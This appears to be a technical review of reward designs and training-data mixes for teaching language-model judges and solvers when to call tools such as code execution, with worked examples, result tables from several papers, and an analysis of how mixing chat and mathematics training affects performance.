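Suppose a user writes: "My gran turns 90 on Saturday and I want to make her laugh. Could you write her card? Exactly 50 words, or it won't fit!" Reply A is pleasant and has 50 words. Reply B is funnier and has 58. The recorded verdict is A, because only A fits on the card.

Another user asks why the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050. Both replies are correct. The first quotes a formula and puts 100 into it. The second pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, giving fifty pairs that each add up to 101. The recorded verdict favours the second reply because it explains why the answer is right.

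A judge with a domain shortcut treats the card as chat and does not run code. It has to estimate the lengths by reading, which small models do badly, and may well choose the funnier reply. It treats the sum as mathematics and writes a program, which prints 5050. Both replies are correct, so the judge still has to decide which is clearer. The shortcut can lead to the wrong verdict on the card, but it probably only wastes time on the sum. The program would be worth running on a harder problem, where the judge would not know in advance that both answers were correct.

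TIR-Judge's training data could teach it either to run code when judging the card or not to. Running code could earn the full reward if the request came from the countable instructions, but not if it came from the helpfulness data, where the no-tool rule applies. The judge sees only the text, so it would learn from whatever tends to distinguish the two sources, such as how people phrase a word limit. It did run code on the letter to a friend, so in at least one case a friendly request did not stop it from using the tool.

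The training data gives the judge less reason to stop running code on the sum, because most of the mathematics pairs in it contain one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge rarely sees two correct solutions that differ only in clarity.

A paired test for judges would change the tone of the card request and its word limit separately, giving four versions that all mention the grandmother's age. The table shows what three judges would do if each followed a single rule perfectly.

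| Version of the request | Runs code to check limits | Runs code unless the tone is friendly | Runs code when it sees a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, exactly 50 words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Friendly, no limit | No | No | Yes |
| Businesslike, exactly 50 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Businesslike, no limit | No | Yes | Yes |

All three judges behave the same way on the businesslike request with a limit. Real judges will not follow one rule so strictly, so a tester would compare how often they call the tool over many requests of each kind. Changing the tone should leave that rate about the same, and removing the limit should lower it.

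### Who decides that a judge needed the tool?

The necessity reward relies on another language model to label when a tool is necessary, and there is no answer key for those labels. If the reward is used to train a judge, this second model must already have the skill that the training is supposed to teach. If it also treats friendly requests as never needing code, the reward will strengthen the shortcut.

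The instructions that Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 Nano would cause a more specific problem if applied to a judge. They list trivial arithmetic, formatting and double-checking as unnecessary uses of a tool. That suits a model solving problems, but much of a judge's work is double-checking. For example, a judge that counts the words in two birthday cards is doing trivial arithmetic to check a format. A necessity reward based on these instructions might penalise the judge for the tool calls that help it most.

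The instructions also base the label on what "a competent model" would need, without specifying which model. Cheng and colleagues criticise this kind of label because one model may need a tool for a problem that another solves easily without one.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels a task as needing a tool for a given model if that model fails it without one, so no second model has to judge. A simple classifier could predict these labels from the model's internal state before the model wrote anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 89% to 96% of the time. But the harder tasks contained much larger numbers or invented names, so the classifier may have been detecting what the prompt looked like rather than whether the model could do the task without a tool.

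This kind of label works less well for judges. A pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time, so a single attempt would label half of its guesses as needing no tool. Requiring ten correct verdicts in a row, as Cheng and colleagues do, reduces this to about one in a thousand. But on open tasks, a judge that disagrees with the annotators about which of two condolence notes is better will fail every time, and the rule will mark the case as needing a tool, even though no program could settle the disagreement.

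Comparing verdicts with and without the tool on the same prompt avoids that error, because a tool that doesn't change the verdicts shows no gain. This comparison takes many more rollouts, and its result still depends on the stored label.

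## Rewards and data selection that discourage needless tool calls

The simplest way to discourage needless tool calls is to reduce the reward for correct answers that used a tool. This doesn't require knowing whether the call was needed, but it also penalizes useful calls. Other methods try to find out whether the model needed the tool, either by comparing the rollouts in a group or by testing the tool's effect before choosing the training questions. All the experiments below trained models that solve problems, most of them with images, and none trained a judge.

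### A fixed charge

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions about pictures, such as who designed the aircraft in a photograph. The model could search the web with the image or with words. Its reward was

R = 0.9 × A × P + 0.1 × F,

where A is 1 for a correct answer, F is 1 for the right format, and P is 1 if the model made no search and 0.1 if it made any. A second search costs nothing extra.

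Read literally, the formula gives a correct, well-formatted answer a reward of 1 without a search and 0.19 with one. But a "penalty factor" of 0.1 could also mean a 10% cut, which would make the reward with a search 0.91. Under the literal reading, searching raises the expected reward only when it makes a correct answer more than ten times as likely, the same condition that TIR-Judge's no-tool rule imposes. A search can meet that condition here, for instance when the model has never seen the aircraft. Under the 10% reading, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 67% is enough.

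The trained model beat an untrained model of the same size that searched on every question and averaged 51.6% over five benchmarks. It came close to a 32-billion-parameter model that also always searched (55.1%), while making over 30% fewer searches. It therefore learned to skip some searches, but this comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Wu and colleagues also balanced the training data, which they consider essential. They had an earlier version of the model try each question eight times, and called a question "search-free" if any attempt succeeded without a search. The final set had about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that did not.

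Zeng and colleagues instead penalize every call by 0.05. *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (2025) also combines correctness and the number of calls in one reward. Chen, Tang and colleagues argue in *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned what they are good for.

Whether that happens depends partly on which answers pay the charge, because GRPO divides the rewards in a group by their spread. Take a group of eight in which four rollouts call a tool once and the charge is 0.1:

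- If all eight are correct, the rewards are 0.9 and 1, and the advantages come out at −1 and +1. A charge of 0.01 would give the same advantages.
- If only rollouts with a call are correct, they all lose the same fraction of their reward, and the division cancels the charge.
- If all eight are wrong and wrong answers pay too, the rewards are −0.1 and 0. The advantages are again −1 and +1, so the model learns to avoid the tool on a problem it can't yet solve.

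Charging only correct answers, as Wu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues do, avoids the last problem.

A charge can also start only after a set number of calls. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models on tasks such as booking travel, which take several calls. Their penalty is proportional to

max(0, n − B) / B,

where n is the number of calls the model made and B is a budget 50% above the number in a reference solution, rounded up. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. Removing this adaptive budget cost about nine points in total over three benchmarks. The method only works if someone has recorded how many calls each task needs.

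### Using the other rollouts in the group

The other rollouts in a GRPO group give some evidence about whether the model needed the tool. In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this evidence to train an 8-billion-parameter model that can run Python to crop, rotate or measure images. A correct answer without code always earns 1. A correct answer with code earns 0.25 if any rollout in the group succeeded without code, and 1 if none did. Wrong answers earn 0. This score makes up 90% of the reward, and the rest depends on format.

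Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training produces very few rollouts without tools, so it seldom shows whether the model could have succeeded without them. Their method, EAPO, makes at least two of every 16 rollouts tool-free by forbidding tools in the prompt and blocking any attempted call. This also provides a comparison when the model would otherwise call a tool in every rollout.

EAPO then multiplies each rollout's reward by

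d + (1 − d) × e^−(c − c_min).

Here d is the share of the group that got the wrong answer, c is the rollout's number of calls, and c_min is the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout. For a rollout without tools, the factor is always 1. If every rollout in the group is right, d is 0 and one call more than the minimum cuts the reward to 37%. If only one rollout in ten is right, one extra call cuts it to 94%.

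As an odd side effect, the formula reduces the punishment for a badly formatted answer when the judge makes extra calls, because that answer's reward is −1 before the multiplication.

A group of eight rollouts on a task that can be solved without code shows how the rules differ. Four rollouts run code once and four don't, and three of each kind are correct. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 for using code, applied only to correct answers, the three correct rollouts with code earn 0.9 each, so the four with code average 0.675 and the four without average 0.75. Beacon gives each correct rollout with code 0.25, which lowers the average for the four with code to 0.19.

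In the second group, only rollouts that use code succeed. Beacon now gives the three correct rollouts the full reward. EAPO does too, because the smallest number of calls in a correct rollout is one. The table shows the average reward with code minus the average without it. These differences exclude the format reward and are calculated before GRPO divides by the spread.

| Correct with code | Correct without | Verdict only | Fixed charge | Beacon | EAPO |
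|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | +0.75 | +0.68 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.75 | +0.65 | 0 | +0.35 |

Beacon handles the first two groups as intended. In the last group, code is four times as reliable as text, but a single lucky success without code removes all incentive to run it.

Wang and colleagues encountered a stronger form of this problem in an earlier design. For each question, they generated an extra set of rollouts without code, and they treated code as unnecessary if any rollout in either set succeeded without it. The model almost stopped running code, and its accuracy fell on benchmarks that require close inspection of images. If a rollout without code succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of four succeeds on 59% of questions, and at least one of twelve succeeds on 93%. Wang and colleagues likewise explain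 that the rule rewards the best of many attempts, although a user gets only one.

### Fewer calls, or better-placed ones?

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus their rule, starting from the same model. They called a problem easy for a model if the model solved it without code at least four times out of five, and hard if the model solved it at most once. The rates of code use are averages over five benchmarks.

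| | GRPO | GRPO with Beacon's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 13 benchmarks | 57.1% | 57.8% |
| Code use on easy problems | 80.1% | 75.9% |
| Code use on hard problems | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| Code use on all problems | 83.2% | 83.4% |

The rule moved some calls from easy problems to hard ones without reducing the total. The model still ran code on three-quarters of the problems it could reliably solve by looking. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues trained it only on problems that the starting model often got wrong, so it had little practice with easy ones.

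The finished Beacon model scores 59.0% across the 13 benchmarks. When a whole group fails, a stronger model writes a hint that doesn't reveal the answer, and the policy model tries again. About 40% of those groups then produce a useful comparison.

Metis, another model that Wang and colleagues tested, was trained to make fewer tool calls in general. It ran code on 33% of its hard problems and 27% of its easy ones. Its low call rate is little evidence of whether it calls tools when they are needed. The two models had different training data, so the rewards alone may not explain the difference between them.

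EAPO's main results for the Qwen models are below. The factual benchmarks use F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference.

| Model and task | GRPO accuracy | EAPO accuracy | GRPO calls | EAPO calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, mathematics | 51.7% | 55.0% | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 3B, factual questions | 36.3% | 42.9% | 2.54 | 2.01 |
| 7B, mathematics | 60.2% | 63.5% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
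| 7B, factual questions | 46.8% | 51.6% | 2.87 | 2.08 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues report a relative performance gain of 7.3%, or about four points, and 18.3% fewer calls across all nine benchmarks. The entire reduction in calls came from factual questions. On the GSM8K word problems, the model still made about one call per problem, although the untrained model scored 90.2% using text alone and EAPO raised this only to 92.0%.

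Some of the accuracy gain is unrelated to tool use, because EAPO also changes how much each word counts in the training update. Without EAPO's reward factor, the 7-billion-parameter model made 3.49 tool calls per question instead of 1.99 on one factual benchmark, and its F1 was three points lower. Removing the factor barely changed the number of calls on the MATH benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not test removing only the forced tool-free rollouts, so the effect of those rollouts is unknown.

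### Choosing the questions instead

Cui and colleagues change which questions the model trains on rather than the reward. Their method, AOVO, gives a 7-billion-parameter model three visual tools: one reads text, one turns charts into tables, and one finds objects and crops the image around them. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how many tool calls the model makes.

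To sort the questions, they test what a tool's result does to the model's own reasoning:

1. The model starts to answer, and they stop it just before its first call, or before its final answer if it makes none.
2. From that point, the model writes four continuations without a tool's result and four with the result from each tool.
3. They subtract the success rate without the result from the success rate with it.

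A question is *repairable* if some tool raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. It is *harmful* if no tool does this and the tool the model chose lowers the rate by at least 50 points. Of the remaining questions, *saturated* ones are those the model gets right at least three times out of four in every branch, and *hard* ones are those it gets right at most once out of four in every branch. The rest are *reasoning-dominated*, meaning that success varies between attempts but depends little on the tool's result.

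Both branches share the same reasoning up to the test, so good reasoning earlier in the rollout can't make the tool look useful. Beacon and EAPO lack this control because they compare whole rollouts. To check for differences due to chance, Cui and colleagues repeated the test without giving either branch a tool's result. Only 2.3% of cases then looked repairable or harmful, compared with 53% with real results.

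The model first imitates about 10,000 examples chosen this way. Reinforcement learning then uses 20,000 questions, of which 50% are repairable, 25% harmful, 10% reasoning-dominated and 15% hard. It leaves out saturated questions. Every 100 steps, Cui and colleagues use recent rollouts to estimate a priority for each category:

s = c × |a| + (1 − c) × max(u, 0).

Here c is the category's call rate, a is the average effect of the tool in rollouts that called it, and u is the effect it would have had in rollouts that did not. A category has high priority if calls change many answers, for better or worse, or if the model is missing useful calls. For example, if c = 0.6, a = −0.3 and u = 0.1, the priority is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. Each category's new sampling share is halfway between its old share and the share based on its priority, subject to a minimum. Hard questions also gain priority when switching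 to a different tool would correct a failed attempt.

These updates add 3.5% to 3.8% to the compute used to generate rollouts, because most of the rollouts already exist. That figure excludes the initial sorting of the questions. Updating every ten steps adds 36% and gave worse results because the estimates were noisier.

| | Perception benchmarks | Reasoning benchmarks | Call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
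| After imitation | 76.2% | 41.0% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 78.8% | 42.8% | 31.0% |
| AOVO, fixed mix | 80.6% | 44.5% | 39.4% |
| AOVO, updated mix | 82.6% | 46.6% | 45.2% |

The fixed starting mix accounts for nearly half of AOVO's advantage over ordinary GRPO, and updating the mix accounts for the rest. On a benchmark that tests reading text in images, access to the tools lowered accuracy by 2.8 points after imitation training but raised it by 4.4 points after AOVO. On a set of visual mathematics problems, the tools' net effect stayed near zero.

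Cui and colleagues then changed one category at a time in the starting mix and renormalised the others.

| Change to the starting mix | Call rate | Perception benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 82.6% |
| No repairable questions | 1.2% | 76.6% |
| Four times as many repairable | 98.1% | 81.2% |
| No harmful questions | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Four times as many harmful | 6.9% | 77.3% |
| Four times as many reasoning-dominated | 72.8% | 78.9% |

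This is the clearest experimental evidence so far that the mix controls how often a model calls a tool. The reward was the same in every run, yet the call rate ranged from about 1% to 98%. Halving or doubling a category changed accuracy by at most about two points, so the mix does not have to be exact.

Most of the changes are in the direction predicted by the earlier calculation with a single call rate. Adding questions where the tool helps increases calls, and adding questions where it hurts reduces them. The exception is the last row, where adding questions on which the tool makes little difference raised the call rate sharply, when it should have had little effect. Cui and colleagues attribute this to tool calls accidentally getting credit for good reasoning.

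### Is a charge on calls a distortion?

Cui and colleagues argue that bonuses and penalties for tool calls change the model's objective and can lead it to call tools almost always or almost never. Zeng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues disagree because they think a reward for the final answer alone does not discourage needless calls.

Beacon's failed design supports the first view, since a badly chosen reward made the model almost stop using code. But AOVO's experiments produced call rates of 1% and 98% with no reward for calls, which suggests that an unbalanced training mixture can cause the same failure as an unbalanced reward.

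The second view is right about calls that never change the answer, since their gain is zero. But a final-answer reward doesn't always increase the number of calls. It did in one of Zeng and colleagues' runs, but ordinary GRPO hardly changed the rate of code use in Beacon's comparison, from 81.8% to 83.2%, and cut the call rate in AOVO's from 57.6% to 31.0%.

None of the main experiments in these papers compares the two approaches on the same model, tools and data. Each team shows that its method beats ordinary GRPO. Training on AOVO's questions with and without a small penalty for tool calls would be a direct test.

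The two sides also define success differently. Cui and colleagues measure how much the tools change accuracy, so a call that changes nothing counts as harmless. A developer who pays for each search or waits for each program also wants to limit the expense and delay, so penalizing calls doesn't distort that developer's objective. AOVO's reinforcement learning also leaves out saturated questions, where needless calls are easiest to make. The model trains on tool-free answers to such questions only during imitation.

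Data selection and penalties can work together. Data selection can teach the model when a tool changes the answer, and a small penalty can discourage calls that don't change it. MMSearch-R1 combines a penalty with balanced data.

### Training a judge without domain labels

TIR-Judge's no-tool rule depends on knowing that a prompt belongs to the safety or helpfulness data. A fixed penalty for tool calls, Beacon, EAPO and AOVO need only the stored verdict, so a developer could apply them to a mixture of checkable and open prompts without labelling each prompt. These methods could allow the judge to run a program that counts the words in a birthday card, but discourage it from writing one to assess a condolence note. The budget that Abdelaziz and colleagues use would be harder to apply to such a mixture, because someone would have to decide how many programs each verdict requires.

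A pairwise judge can be right by guessing, which can make code seem unnecessary even when it helps. Suppose one of two birthday cards has the required 50 words, and the judge picks it 95% of the time with code and 50% without. In a group of four code rollouts and four text rollouts, there is a 94% chance that at least one text rollout is right by luck. When that happens, Beacon treats code as unnecessary. The table gives the expected reward under each rule for this prompt and for one on which the judge is right 70% of the time with or without code.

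| | Code helps (95% against 50%) | Code makes no difference (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without code, any rule | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| With code, fixed charge of 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| With code, EAPO | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| With code, Beacon | 0.28 | 0.18 |

All three rules discourage the useless tool call. Beacon also discourages the useful call, even though that call nearly doubles the judge's accuracy, and EAPO barely favours it. Only the fixed penalty, which uses the least information, keeps most of the incentive to make the useful call. A version of Beacon's rule for judges would have to compare success rates with and without code, rather than look for a single success.

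Guessing also affects AOVO's sorting. If the judge is right half the time in both branches, a useless tool would look repairable on 14% of prompts and harmful on another 14% with four continuations per branch. With 16 continuations per branch, each figure falls to about 0.35%, but the test takes four times as much compute. A pointwise judge has a similar problem when its training data consists of pairs, because it can also rank two responses correctly by luck.

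Wrong labels, which are probably more common in open tasks, cause further errors because they shrink the measured gain from a tool but not the penalty for using it. Suppose code raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 80%, and a call deducts 0.1 from the reward of 1 for matching the label. With correct labels, a call raises the expected reward from 0.70 to 0.72. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the judge matches the label 60% of the time without code and 65% with it. The call then lowers the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.585, so training discourages a tool that still helps.

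Data selection can make the problem worse by picking out the prompts with wrong labels. In a pairwise task, reversing the label turns a repairable prompt into a harmful one, and sampling more continuations would not correct the error. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, code helps on 100 and hurts on 20, and that 20% of the labels are wrong. The harmful category would then contain 16 prompts where code really hurts and 20 where it helps but the label is wrong, so more than half of its examples would teach the judge to distrust a correct count. AOVO's starting mix would give this small category a quarter of the training.

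## What training on one kind of task does to performance on the other

The mix of training tasks affects both how accurate a model is on each kind of task and how often it calls a tool. Adding mathematics to a judge's training data might improve its verdicts on condolence notes, make them worse, or reduce how much it trains on them. Most of the evidence comes from policy models, and it is unclear how much of it applies to judges.

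### Chat and mathematics in equal parts

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,144 chat prompts, on 8,172 math problems, or on a 1:1 mixture of the two. A program checked the math answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the chat responses. The model had already learned by imitation to reason in text before answering.

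They measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, which both use a language model to compare each response with one from a GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of wins, adjusted for length. WildBench uses a checklist for each prompt and gives a score from −100 to 100.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.8% | 29.7% | −1.6 |
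| Chat only | 19.4% | 52.3% | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0% | 39.0% | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7% | 28.5% | −1.8 |

Training on the mixture kept 88% of the gain from mathematics-only training on MATH-500 and 88% of the gain from chat-only training on WildBench. On AlpacaEval 2, it kept only 41% of the chat-only gain. For a second version of the model, which answers without reasoning first, the corresponding figures were 99%, 90% and 49%.

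Chat training made the models worse at following instructions that can be checked by counting. On IFEval, the reasoning model in the table fell from 56.0% to 36.4%, and three other reasoning models lost 6 to 15 points. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". A judge that could run code would catch violations of that instruction.

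### Dilution or conflict?

Every run lasted 120 updates of 64 prompts each. The mixed run alternated between chat and mathematics batches, so it made only 60 chat updates, half as many as the chat-only run. Its lower AlpacaEval score could be due to *dilution*, meaning less training on chat, or to *conflict*, meaning that the mathematics updates undid some of what the chat updates taught.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough estimate of the dilution. The reasoning model scored 48.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.4 on WildBench when it trained on only 4,000 chat prompts. If that run made one pass through its prompts, it made about 62 updates, close to the 60 chat updates in the mixed run. Halving the chat training would then lower the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.8 points, while mixing in mathematics lowered it by 13.3. With 2,000 prompts, or about 31 updates on the same assumption, the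 model scored 44.1%, five points above the model trained on the mixture.

This suggests some conflict as well as dilution. But Bhaskar and colleagues do not give the number of updates for the smaller data sets. If those runs also lasted 120 updates and repeated their prompts, they had as much chat training as the full run, and the comparison does not test for dilution.

### Four causes and how to separate them

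A *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the reward fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose half the updates come from chat and half from mathematics, and the two gradients are equally long. For small steps, progress on chat is then about

(1 + cosine) / 2

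of what the same number of chat-only updates would bring.

| Cosine | Progress on chat | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 20% | Conflict adds to the dilution |
| 0 | 50% | Dilution only |
| +0.6 | 80% | Shared skills offset some of the dilution |

Benchmark scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so half the updates often bring more than half the gain. Readers therefore can't infer a score directly from this table.

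The fourth possible cause is the scale of the rewards. A program gives 0 or 1, so its rewards have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The scores from Bhaskar and colleagues' reward model have a standard deviation of about 13.6. If the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, a chat response's advantage can be more than 20 times as large as a mathematics answer's. Dividing by each group's spread, as in step 4 of the GRPO example, removes this difference. Scale probably doesn't explain the lower AlpacaEval score, because the larger rewards would have favoured chat.

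Three tests would separate these causes:

1. Compare the mixed run with a chat-only run that stops after the same number of chat updates. Equal scores would point to dilution alone. A lower score for the mixed run would point to conflict or badly balanced rewards, and a higher one to shared skills.
2. Repeat the mixed run with the chat rewards multiplied by different constants. If the chat and mathematics scores shift, the scale matters.
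3. Measure the cosine between the two gradients at several points in training. A negative value would be direct evidence of conflict.

Each test needs several runs, because the scores of two identical runs can differ by chance.

### The same prompts with a different reward

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not trained as an assistant, and used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is another chat benchmark scored by a language model.

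| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, program | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics with program, half chat with reward model | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model on both | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
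| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as mathematics training did, even though the reward model had no reference answers. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors and found that most of the improvement came from better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0%, while formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. The researchers suggest that a strong reward model may recognise some correct reasoning.

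They also found that 1,000 prompts gave most of the gain on checkable tasks, while the gain on chat kept growing with more prompts and proportionally more updates. Halving both kinds of data would therefore lower performance more on chat than on mathematics, even if the two kinds did not conflict. This fits Bhaskar and colleagues' results on MATH-500 and AlpacaEval 2, but WildBench scores hardly changed between 2,000 and 8,000 chat prompts.

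The two half-and-half runs used the same kinds of prompts in the same proportions, so the 7.5-point difference between them on AlpacaEval 2 comes from the reward, not from dilution. The reward model may teach some chat skills even on mathematics problems. When all the prompts were mathematics problems, switching from the program to the reward model added 4.4 points.

The scale of the rewards may also contribute to the loss in chat performance. In the run with two kinds of reward, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the program's scores of 0 and 1. A 10-point difference between two chat responses then counted half as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Their algorithm, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of comparing a group of responses to one prompt, so it doesn't divide rewards by the group's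 spread. A smaller divisor would therefore give chat more weight. The loss may also be specific to AlpacaEval 2, because the two runs scored almost the same on Arena-Hard.

### One kind of task after the other

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found much less transfer from chat to mathematics. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained as an assistant, and used online direct preference optimisation. In this method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes a better one more probable relative to a worse one. The pair is a correct and an incorrect answer for mathematics, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses for chat. Only the order within a pair matters, so different reward scales are unlikely to have caused these results.

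| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% | 61.2% |

Chat training lowered the MATH-500 score by 12 points here but raised it by almost 8 in Yin and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different starting models, reward models and algorithms, and it is unclear which of these explains the opposite results. Knowing that a data set consists of chat tasks is therefore not enough to predict its effect on math performance.

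The model trained on both together nearly matched the mathematics specialist and did slightly better than the chat specialist. However, the chat specialist trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, while the joint run had 50,000 chat prompts and could last 15,000 steps. The joint run may have had much more chat training than the specialist, whereas the mixed run in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment had less. The small improvement on chat is therefore weak evidence that mathematics helped.

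The joint run also had 100,000 mathematics problems, twice as many as chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues chose this ratio because about half of the mathematics problems produce unanimous groups, which training skips. The effective ratio of mathematics to chat was therefore about 1:1.

The sequential runs are more informative. When the chat specialist then trained only on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score rose by another nine points, which additional chat updates can't explain. Lanchantin and colleagues think the score rose because both chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and code. But mathematics training raised the original model's score by only four points, so that may not be the whole explanation.

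In the opposite order, the model lost all its gains in mathematics and ended 14 points below where it started. This looks like conflict, with the later updates overwriting the earlier ones. Either mixing the two kinds of task or ending with mathematics prevented most of the loss.

### Training together or merging afterwards

A developer can also train a separate specialist for each kind of task, then combine them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares this with joint training in five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following, and multi-step tasks with tools. All five are checkable, so the results do not cover combining checkable and open tasks.

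Each model started from the same version of Qwen3-4B, which had been trained to imitate 14 million examples. The specialists trained with GRPO for 400 steps each, and the joint model trained for 1,000 steps on all the data. The specialists were then combined in several ways. *Weight merging* combines the models' parameters without further training. The simplest version averages them. Another version, Ties-merging, drops small changes and resolves cases where a parameter increased in some specialists and decreased in others, then combines the remaining changes. In *distillation*, a new model learns to match the predictions of the right specialist for each prompt.

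| Method | Average of nine benchmarks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0% | – |
| Specialists, simple average | 53.7% | 15,779 |
| Specialists, Ties-merging | 61.0% | 15,779 |
| Specialists, distillation | 61.6% | 17,230 |
| Joint training | 61.2% | 10,051 |

Simple averaging does poorly partly because it shrinks each specialist's changes to a fifth of their size, another form of dilution. Joint training, Ties-merging and distillation are about equally accurate, but joint training takes 58% as much computing time as the distillation route. When each specialist trains for only 200 steps, so that the total matches the joint run, the merged model averages 57.0%, about four points below the jointly trained model.

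Joint training worked well even though it gave each domain fewer updates than its specialist had. Tool tasks made up about 12% of the joint data, or roughly 117 steps' worth, while the tool specialist trained for 400 steps. The joint model still scored 60.7% on the tool benchmark, compared with 59.1% for the specialist. It also beat the mathematics specialist by about three points on each of two AIME competitions, but it scored about two points below the coding specialist on each of two coding benchmarks. Shared skills seem to have more than made up for the fewer updates in most domains, though some of these differences are small.

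Averages can hide gains and losses on individual problems. In the published table for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12, worse on nine and equally well on nine. (The accompanying text gives 16 gains and 11 losses.) Its success rate on one problem rose from 5% to 55%, and on another it fell from 81% to 58%.

The specialists' weights also show little sign of conflict. Reinforcement learning changed about 30% of the weights examined, and the changed weights overlapped far more between specialists than chance would predict. Where they overlapped, the changes had a modest positive cosine similarity, which was higher among the mathematics, coding and science specialists. This comparison uses the total changes over a whole run, so it could miss conflicts during training.

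Training on any of the other four domains alone changed the tool benchmark score by at most about half a point. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes this to the lack of tool calls in those domains' rollouts. Those domains helped only when the training also included tool tasks. Similarly, a judge is unlikely to learn to write useful programs by training on condolence notes and text-only reasoning.

### The same models as judges

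*To Mix or To Merge* also tested how well the models judged their own answers in every domain except tool tasks. In the *outcome* test, the model was given only the final answer and judged whether it was correct. In the *process* test, it was given only the reasoning and judged whether this was enough to support a correct answer. The paper compared both verdicts with the truth.

| Model | Outcome test | Process test |
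|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Mathematics specialist | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Instruction specialist | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| Tool specialist | 77.1% | 91.1% |
| Weight merging | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Joint training | 73.9% | 58.1% |

The jointly trained model was among the best at solving problems but by far the worst at judging reasoning. The paper interprets this as interference between domains and recommends merging when a model's ability to check its own work matters.

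The scores are hard to compare, however, because the models judged different answers. After joint training, about 73% of a model's answers in these domains were correct, compared with 59% before reinforcement learning. A judge that approved every answer would get those same scores. The joint model's 73.9% on the outcome test is therefore hardly better than the 73% it would get by approving everything, while the original model's 71.8% is well above the corresponding 59%.

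The fall on the process test comes largely from instruction following, where the joint model scored 27.5%. Most of this fall can't come from the judge approving a good plan without noticing that the final text breaks the rules, which is the paper's general explanation for low scores in this domain. About 94% of the joint model's responses on this benchmark were correct, so wrongly approving the rest would lower its score by only about 6 points. If the score is simple accuracy, then out of every 100 responses, at least 66 must have been correct ones that the joint model rejected.

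These rejections could have several causes. The instructions tell the judge to choose "insufficient" when in doubt, and it often can't tell from reasoning without the final text whether a response has exactly 150 words. The scoring also counts a missing verdict as a rejection. The joint model may therefore have become more cautious or worse at following the verdict format, without becoming worse at recognising errors. Separate rates for wrong approvals, wrong rejections and missing verdicts would distinguish these possibilities.

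The clearest positive result is the tool specialist's process score, which rose from 83.3% to 91.1% after reinforcement learning. Its own accuracy in these domains rose only slightly, so the models before and after training judged answers of similar quality. The paper attributes the higher process score to practice in checking intermediate results from tools. This is encouraging for judges that run code, but the result comes from one model and one prompt for each test, and none of the models were trained on judging.

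### What carries over to trained judges

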